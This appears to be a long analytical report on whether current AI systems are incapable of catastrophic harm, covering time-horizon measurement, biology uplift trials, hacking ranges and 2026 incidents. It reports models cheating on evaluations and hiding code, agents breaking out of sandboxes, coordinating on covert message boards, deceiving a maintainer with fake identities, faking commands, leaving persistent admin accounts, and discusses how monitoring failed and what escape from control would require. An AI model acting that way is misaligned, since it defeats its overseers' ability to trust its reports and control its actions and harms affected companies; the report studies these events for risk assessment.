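In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had run short of difficult tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said that no task was longer than 30 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the data hardly show where its success rate starts to fall. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as the reason the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

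Failing a very easy task can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. According to METR's note, the logistic curve is very sensitive to how models do on such tasks. If a strong model fails a two-minute task, perhaps because of a badly worded instruction, the fitted curve becomes flatter. It then drops below 80% at a shorter task length and can drop below 50% at a longer one. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

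The human times also introduce errors, which can make the horizons too long or too short. METR roughly estimates that correcting for noise in the times would cut frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a cut of 60% or none at all. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. This makes the tasks look harder and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

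ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. This might not hold if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test. The growth of the horizon is therefore better established than its level, which is a problem for inability arguments because they depend on the level.

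Steady growth in time horizons may not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

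*How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing that the straight line on METR's chart is almost guaranteed because METR assumes a logistic curve, mostly adds models it expects to set records, and uses the kinds of task that developers are working hard to improve on. The last two points have some merit. But a logistic curve can't produce a trend by itself, and the line would flatten if new models stopped solving longer tasks.

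### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had a different problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for marking. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness, though it says the wording of instructions can also affect the rate.

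The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

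Scoring a cheat as a failure makes sense for measuring how much legitimate work a model can do, but less sense for arguing that the model lacks dangerous abilities. A model that finds a hole in the test and gets at the hidden answers has failed to write the program it was asked for, but it has shown some skill at hacking, which is one of the abilities the evaluators are worried about. The lower score is therefore not necessarily the cautious estimate. Counting the cheat as a full success would also be wrong, since stealing the answer to a 270-hour task may take very little time or skill.

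METR still reached a conclusion, using other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research, and did not think that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That's a reasonable judgement, but evaluators who rely on the trend would be slow to notice a model that broke it.

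METR also said it had concentrated on capability because it considered capability "a more important limiting factor" than alignment for the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from current models. It thought people were safe from such a catastrophe more because the models lacked the ability to cause one than because they were well behaved. This strongly supports the critics' second premise as it stood in June, and it comes from an organisation that takes the danger seriously. But it is less reassuring than it first appears, because METR expects alignment to matter more as models improve, and it had just watched this one cheat and conceal misbehaviour.

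### Was the model trying?

An inability argument is appealing partly because it doesn't depend on a system's propensities. Testing for inability does depend on them, because a failed test shows inability only if the model performed as well as it could. Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model does worse on a test than it could. A model might sandbag because someone trained or told it to, or because it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions.

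In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR describes how it checked whether GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. An AI system reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote down as it worked, which helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions too, and METR said the answers made it more confident that the results weren't misleading.

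This method works only as long as models write down what they are doing. If a developer punishes a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Based on what OpenAI told them about Sol's training, METR's evaluators praised the company for not training against the model's written reasoning, because avoiding such training reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

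A model that sandbags only in tests also has to be able to recognise a test. Sol seemed able to do so. METR reported that it showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about its test environment. But a model might notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Sol's cheating suggests that it wasn't sandbagging, at least on those tasks, since a model that steals answers is trying to get a higher score.

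METR found the openness of Sol's misbehaviour fairly reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught various incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and METR took this as a sign that the company would catch more serious misalignment too. But METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release can't settle whether they have, and METR says that doing so would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

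Evaluators can't trust a good record or a bad score indefinitely. If a model does much worse on one dangerous subject than on all the related ones, they have reason to be suspicious. A model that underperformed equally on every subject would be harder to catch, but it would also have to underperform on the benchmarks its developer uses to sell it.

### Work that a computer can't mark

A program could check the answers to nearly all of METR's original tasks. Developers can use the same kind of checking to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This has worked very well for coding and mathematics. It is harder when people disagree about what counts as success, or when they have to wait months to find out whether something succeeded, as with choosing a research direction.

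METR therefore began using a small number of harder tests. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks over ten business days (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

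The November update went further. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. In one task, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

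AI models are getting better at designing evaluations. According to Faisal, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year before. METR included only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them. Most of the human completion times in the new set are also estimates. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

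Evidence from real workplaces mostly agrees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style time-horizon estimates with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. He calculated that at an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which was about nine minutes.

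Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam's long estimates were converted from an index of many benchmarks, not measured by METR. METR also bases its task lengths on people who are new to a project. An employee who knew the code would work faster, so the same job would count as a shorter task inside the company. Some tasks that staff give an AI may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, it would take many such corrections to eliminate a factor of 33, and Kwa and colleagues had already found in 2025 that models did much worse on messier tasks.

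How reassuring this is about catastrophe depends on the kind of work the harm involves. Breaking into computers is a lot like the tasks on which models do best, because an intruder finds out at once whether a stolen password works, so the long horizons are the relevant ones. Undermining a company's control over many months without raising suspicion gives much less feedback, and a single misjudgement could expose the whole attempt, so the poor results on judgement are better evidence that models can't do this kind of work.

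## How close are today's systems to escaping human control?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues' second International AI Safety Report found early signs of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but not at levels that would make one possible. The report gave three main reasons. Agents could not yet work alone for long, because they failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not get round unexpected obstacles. They had managed to keep themselves running only in certain laboratory experiments. And a real loss of control would require an agent to combine several abilities in sequence, over a long period and outside the laboratory, which no system could yet do.

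Much of their evidence was already old. Their examples of a model noticing it was being tested came from o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and their chart on self-replication covered GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimates of leading models' time horizons have grown roughly twentyfold since o3, though METR changed its tasks in between. So the verdict could have been right about the models of 2025 but wrong by December 2026. The best new evidence comes from several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions.

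### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn real weaknesses in software into working attacks. The agents worked in sandboxes, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking so the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

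According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began two months earlier with a more routine task. On 8 May OpenAI mistakenly asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to break into one of the few things it could reach, a server that supplied software packages, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent, which was missing a file, left a note on the server in case another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used what they learned there to reach the internet.

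OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw some of the activity around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to halt the test. By then agents had administrator control of the server, and they kept it for more than a week, until their traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later agents had built another message board by a different method, and by 9 July they had got onto the internet through a second previously unknown flaw.

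Agents in several test runs then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. They found login details that users had accidentally exposed online, and used these and flaws in the company's systems to gain administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the most important week. Ajeya Cotra, one of its three investigators, found the attack much larger than she had expected. According to her figures, quoted in Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. The main message board held over 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. The agents had also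 worked out a way to cheat that would recover the answer to any ExploitGym task. To develop it, some agents risked failing their own task, often under pressure from the rest, so that the others could learn something.

Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access on 13 July, after its AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then the campaign had lasted about four and a half days, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI did not spot the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. A legal advocacy group has since sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law.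 OpenAI calls the suit meritless but accepts that the breach was serious, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

The attack is strong evidence that agents can find unknown flaws, share what they learn and sustain a project for days, but weaker evidence that they can escape human control, because the victim noticed them and shut them out.

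### A wiki, a software project and a simulation that wasn't one

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public websites, including a small German wiki run by volunteers. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was to look things up on the web over several rounds, which had nothing to do with hacking. They were not supposed to be able to post anything, but they posted to share answers and ways around their restrictions. They also impersonated the site's moderators, tried to predict which questions they would get next, and set up regular signals to find out when their runs would end.

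The wiki's owner deleted some of the messages, and the agents noticed. Von Arx and colleagues believe OpenAI also discovered the message board, but the company said nothing in public. They think these agents were probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, at least two groups of agents came up with the same idea. The episode is good evidence that the agents cooperated and got past a restriction, but not that they were stealthy, because they left thousands of messages where anyone could read them.

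The third incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents from Anthropic and OpenAI during hacking tests with permissive rules and access to real outside systems. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to real people, some of which contained harmful code. AISI had never seen an agent do this before. AISI's security alert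 went off because the agent had used an anonymising network.

Alspach (2026) points out in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in these tests, and adds that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The model therefore didn't break out, but the tests show what an agent may do with access it already has.

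Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left it online. A model that believes its target is simulated has not decided to attack a real one, so these cases are weak evidence of a harmful propensity, but they do show that the models could break into real systems. Besides the configuration error, Anthropic also blames the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

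These four cases seem to be rare. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 test records, but didn't find the fourth until August because the search had skipped some records. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. But in most of those records, the model had no opportunity to do anything similar, so the rate at which Claude misbehaves when it has the opportunity is higher than four in 481 million.

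### The February findings, ability by ability

AI agents have become much better at working autonomously for long periods. Bengio and colleagues had stressed that agents lose track of their progress, but the agents in July got round this by keeping notes. No single agent had to work for four and a half days, because agents in separate test runs picked up tools, passwords and findings from the message board and carried on from there. They also adapted to a large obstacle when OpenAI closed their first route to the internet. The improvement also shows in ordinary work. Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, writes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But people are on hand to correct that work, and an agent working against its developer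 would not have their help.

The evidence of AI deception has moved from the laboratory to the real world. The examples in February were simple. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models switched off simulated monitoring and then lied about it. One game-playing AI excused its silence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. By the summer, an agent was inventing people to deceive a stranger. In the Hugging Face case, about 7% of the records that METR's investigators studied showed an agent appearing to run one command while actually running another. Cotra thought these were small and fairly obvious trials, but added that more extensive fakery would be hard to rule out because it might be harder to detect.

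Bengio and colleagues observed that when models deceive, they usually fail in basic ways or get caught. But researchers learn only about the deceptions that somebody catches, so they would see mostly clumsy ones whether or not there were any skillful ones. They therefore can't tell from the record how well today's best models lie, though this is no reason to assume that skillful deceptions exist.

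It is hard to tell how much the agents' evasion of oversight reflects their skill and how much it reflects OpenAI's mistakes. The agents got past real controls at a leading AI company, which goes well beyond disabling simulated ones. But the monitoring did raise an alert on 27 June, and people decided to let the test continue. OpenAI also says that the system-level safeguards it uses on its products, which were not running during the tests, would have detected the attack as unsafe. The agents mostly got past people who weren't looking closely, and nobody yet knows how they would do under closer oversight.

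Self-replication has changed least, as far as the incidents show. In February, models did well on some of the tasks involved in obtaining computing power but could not reliably complete some key steps, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. In one laboratory study, a model copied files to new servers after researchers had presented the files to it as its own code and weights. Those tests need repeating with current models. The agents in July ran commands on somebody else's servers, but running a frontier model there would require the model's weights, a lot of specialised hardware and a way to keep both without the owner noticing. The agents achieved a more limited kind of persistence by creating an administrator's account that outlasted the test run.

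Agents have also become better at gaining resources, mostly information and access. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login details in a public dataset and passed them to the others. The agents on the wiki seem to have obtained disposable email addresses. An AI population that could defeat humanity, as Holden Karnofsky describes it, would need much more than this, including a steady income and computers that people can't easily switch off. None of these agents needed money for its task, so we can't tell from these incidents whether agents could earn or steal enough of it.

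Persuasion remains the hardest to judge. Experiments before February found that AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. The AISI case shows that an agent may try to manipulate a particular person without being told to, but not that agents are good at it, and the public challenge suggests that at least one person saw through the attempt. The agents in July persuaded one another to make sacrifices for the group, but they were copies of the same two models with similar aims, so they were much easier to persuade than a suspicious engineer would be.

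Of Bengio and colleagues' points, the one about combining abilities has held up worst, because agents can now do this outside the laboratory. In the attack on Hugging Face, they planned, cooperated, evaded controls and stole credentials, in sequence, over several days and against a real company. The broader conclusion has held up better, because the combination did not include any way for the agents to survive once people had found out.

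### Badly confined tools, or an early form of the danger?

People who aren't alarmed by the incidents have good arguments. Moody calls talk of agents going "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, though he admits that it is hard to describe agents pressing one another to make sacrifices without anthropomorphizing them. LeCun and Mitchell stressed the poor security around the July tests, and OpenAI's timeline supports their point. In all the hacking tests, testers had removed the usual safeguards and had either given the models internet access or left a way to get it. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve their tasks. On this view, the agents were tools behaving as such tools normally do, and the remedy is better security.

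Some agents hacked without being asked to. The first attempt to break into the package server came from an agent with a spreadsheet to complete, and the agents on the wiki were looking things up. In both cases the agents had ordinary office work and treated a restriction as one more obstacle. OpenAI's sandbox was insecure, but no person had discovered some of its flaws, and a developer can't fix a flaw that only its agents have found.

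Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. He used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. He told senators that the agents knew their actions were outside the scope of their tasks and carried on, despite some alignment training and reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. If he is right, the alignment tests missed something important, and better sandboxes would contain the problem but not fix it.

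Cotra compared the attack with the cheating that models were doing six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of how the agents behaved (the scale of their cooperation, the ambition of their goals, their deceptiveness), not a measure of how close they came to taking over anything. She thinks that after another jump of the same size, agents could be motivated to try to keep a secret operation running inside their own company.

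The sceptics' best remaining point is that, as far as anyone knows, the agents were pursuing only better test scores. But their goals were less tied to single tasks than this suggests, since some agents gave up their own chance of success for the group's. Training may also have made this cooperation last. OpenAI says that the agents that built the second message board came from a model it had trained while the first board was in use. If cooperating earned higher scores in training, training would have reinforced it, and every new copy of the model would start with the same tendency. A bad goal could therefore outlast the task in which it arose, even if the model doesn't want anything in the human sense.

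### How experts judge the present risk

On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" that focused mainly on the attack on Hugging Face. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

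Outsiders have had trouble getting those facts. Kokotajlo told the same hearing that there had been several such groups of agents and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems. He also said that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident, for six days on site. The most detailed independent account of any of these events therefore leaves out the earlier incidents in training and what the agents later did to OpenAI itself.

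Even Kokotajlo, one of the most alarmed witnesses, placed the worst danger in the future. He fears that if something similar happens in a year or two with far more capable systems, "we may not notice until it is too late". He expects noticing to get harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to tamper with the evidence. Hobbhahn gave senators a similar warning about the tools for detecting misaligned AI.

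METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Before the July attack, METR had concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going. Cotra wrote after the attack that frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert and persistent rogue deployment in six months, which implies that she did not think they could yet.

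Anthropic's assessment of its own models is calmer, but the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that in August the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which is close to an inability argument. Anthropic also considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did have one, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

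The safeguards are therefore the weakest part of the case, which rests mostly on Anthropic's beliefs about the models themselves. Anthropic says those beliefs could be wrong because its models might be better at acting in secret than it thinks, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger.

METR's October review of this argument is the closest thing to an outside check, but Jurkovic and colleagues themselves call it "relatively lightweight". They worked under an older agreement that gave them less access than Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can judge whether its reasoning is coherent, but not whether the monitoring works as Anthropic describes it. The eleven months of missing weapons filters suggest that the monitoring is worth checking.

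### What is still missing

In these incidents, people easily regained control once they knew about the problem. Hugging Face revoked some credentials and rebuilt some machines. The models themselves seem to have stayed on computers that a developer or tester controlled, so someone could have switched them off at any time.

To get beyond that, agents would need somewhere else to run. They would have to copy their own weights from one of the most closely guarded parts of a company, find enough specialised hardware to run them, and either pay for that hardware or hide their use of it from its owner. Anyone who found them could still cut the power, so they would also need many separate hosts or people willing to protect them. They would also need a motive for doing all this, and the goal of getting a high score on a test would not be enough.

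To escape human control, today's agents would also have to be much more discreet. Agents have crashed a server, posted thousands of messages on a public website and argued openly with a maintainer. These signs were visible, though people were slow to act on them. A system that planned to stay hidden for months would have to avoid leaving such signs.

The event to watch for is an agent continuing to act after its operators have seriously tried to stop it. The closest case so far is the second message board, which agents built three days after OpenAI took the first server offline. But they could build it only because OpenAI had restarted the tests the day before.

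## How much could today's systems help people cause mass harm?

Misuse requires less capable AI than an escape from human control does, because people supply the goal and can do the parts of the work that the AI can't. An AI too weak to be dangerous by itself may therefore still be dangerous when people misuse it. The best evidence on how much AI helps concerns biological weapons and hacking.

### How researchers measure uplift

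Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources available to them. The most convincing way to measure it is a randomised trial. Researchers split volunteers into two groups at random, give everyone the same task and internet access, and give AI to only one group. If 20% of people succeed with AI and 10% without it, the uplift is twofold. It would also be twofold if the success rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the ratio means little without the success rates.

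Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. The cheapest are done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer biology questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for longer tasks involving code. A study like this can show whether AI gives beginners better answers, but not whether they could use them in a laboratory.

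### The first studies and the Virology Capabilities Test

Early trials found that AI gave people little extra help. In a study published in January 2024, Christopher Mouton and two colleagues at RAND had small teams play the part of attackers and spend seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were.

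The same month, OpenAI published a test of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. With access to GPT-4, the experts' accuracy was 0.88 points higher out of 10 and the students' was 0.25 higher, differences small enough to be due to chance.

These studies supported the critics at the time, but the models they tested were far weaker than today's.

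Models soon did far better on written questions. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and diagnosing failed experiments, 172 of which rely on images. Respondents must pick all the correct statements from a list, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts (METR, 2026).

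That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only repeat what anyone could look up, because the experts could look things up too. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the VCT's text-only questions to assess a newer model, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

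### The largest laboratory trial

The few hands-on studies published by 2025 were pilots with ten people or fewer, or covered only short pieces of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the first large trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked without guidance in daily four-hour sessions for eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy.

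By lot, 77 of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the companies' biological safety filters were off. The other 76 had only the internet. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.)

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

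Critics can fairly cite this result, but nine successes are too few to settle much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI either greatly hindering participants or helping them more than twofold. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

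The other measures mostly favoured AI, though modestly. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group was about six days faster. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded on 21 of them. When they pooled the data afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that they made no difference.

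A 1.4-fold uplift on each of several steps can multiply into a much larger overall gain. Suppose a project has five steps and a beginner has a 30% chance of completing each, which gives a 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, chance of completing all five. If AI raises each chance to 42%, the total rises to about 1.3%, more than five times as high, though nearly 99% of attempts still fail. Real gains probably multiply less than this, since the same careful people tend to succeed at every step. Hong and colleagues estimated only a 1.3-fold uplift for the three central tasks together.

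### Why good answers don't make a good experimenter

Experts wrote the VCT's questions, and the wording already contains much of what a beginner lacks. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it usefully and recognise a bad answer. The models in the trial often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, so although people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

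Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

Part of the problem may have been how people used the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what is wrong with a dish of cells. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using it more would probably not have been enough on its own.

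The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials without raising suspicion, produce a dangerous pathogen instead of a harmless one, and release it effectively. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet as far as anyone knows its biological attacks killed nobody. Its deadly attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 used sarin, a chemical nerve agent.

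Aum's failure is more reassuring about beginners than about a well-funded group that lacks only specialist knowledge, because AI is best at supplying knowledge. Anthropic wrote its threshold for novel weapons with such a group in mind. Trials with novices can't show how much AI would help a group like this. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says researchers should start piloting trials now to measure how much AI helps experts, and warns that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

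The evidence is also old for this field. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, partly because newer tools make fewer of the errors that held their volunteers back. By December 2026, the models in their trial were more than a year out of date. The developers' precautionary decisions about their biological thresholds don't make up for the lack of newer evidence, because they didn't depend on showing that a model could get a beginner through the work.

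### What frontier models can do as hackers

Hackers face fewer of these obstacles, because they work entirely on computers and need no rare materials. If one attack fails, they can move on to another target.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into without human help. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models had solved its hardest range. Earlier that year, models were still failing many of their attempts on easier ranges, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

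| Range | What it simulates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
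| | | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had not deliberately planted a way into Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also cautions that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

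The missing security team is probably the most important of these. In tests by the company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was hardly any better at avoiding detection, with 52% compared with 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers could use the model to do meaningful harm to real systems, but that it was not able to successfully attack fully hardened targets.

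noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, but 39% on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months. That drop supports Gary Marcus's view that models do worse on unfamiliar cases, though the ability to exploit 39% of recent flaws would still be very useful to a criminal.

The public gets Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Users can keep trying after a refusal, so the company also monitors accounts across conversations and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

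### What attackers have done with AI

Most attackers don't need Astra. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security testers had built to probe their clients' networks with AI agents. The attackers combined this software with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

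The NCSC said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions might be harder to detect.

The lack of new techniques partly supports the critics, but speed and low cost matter too, because an attacker who can test many more systems will find more that are vulnerable. The NCSC described the tools as "an uplift in capability".

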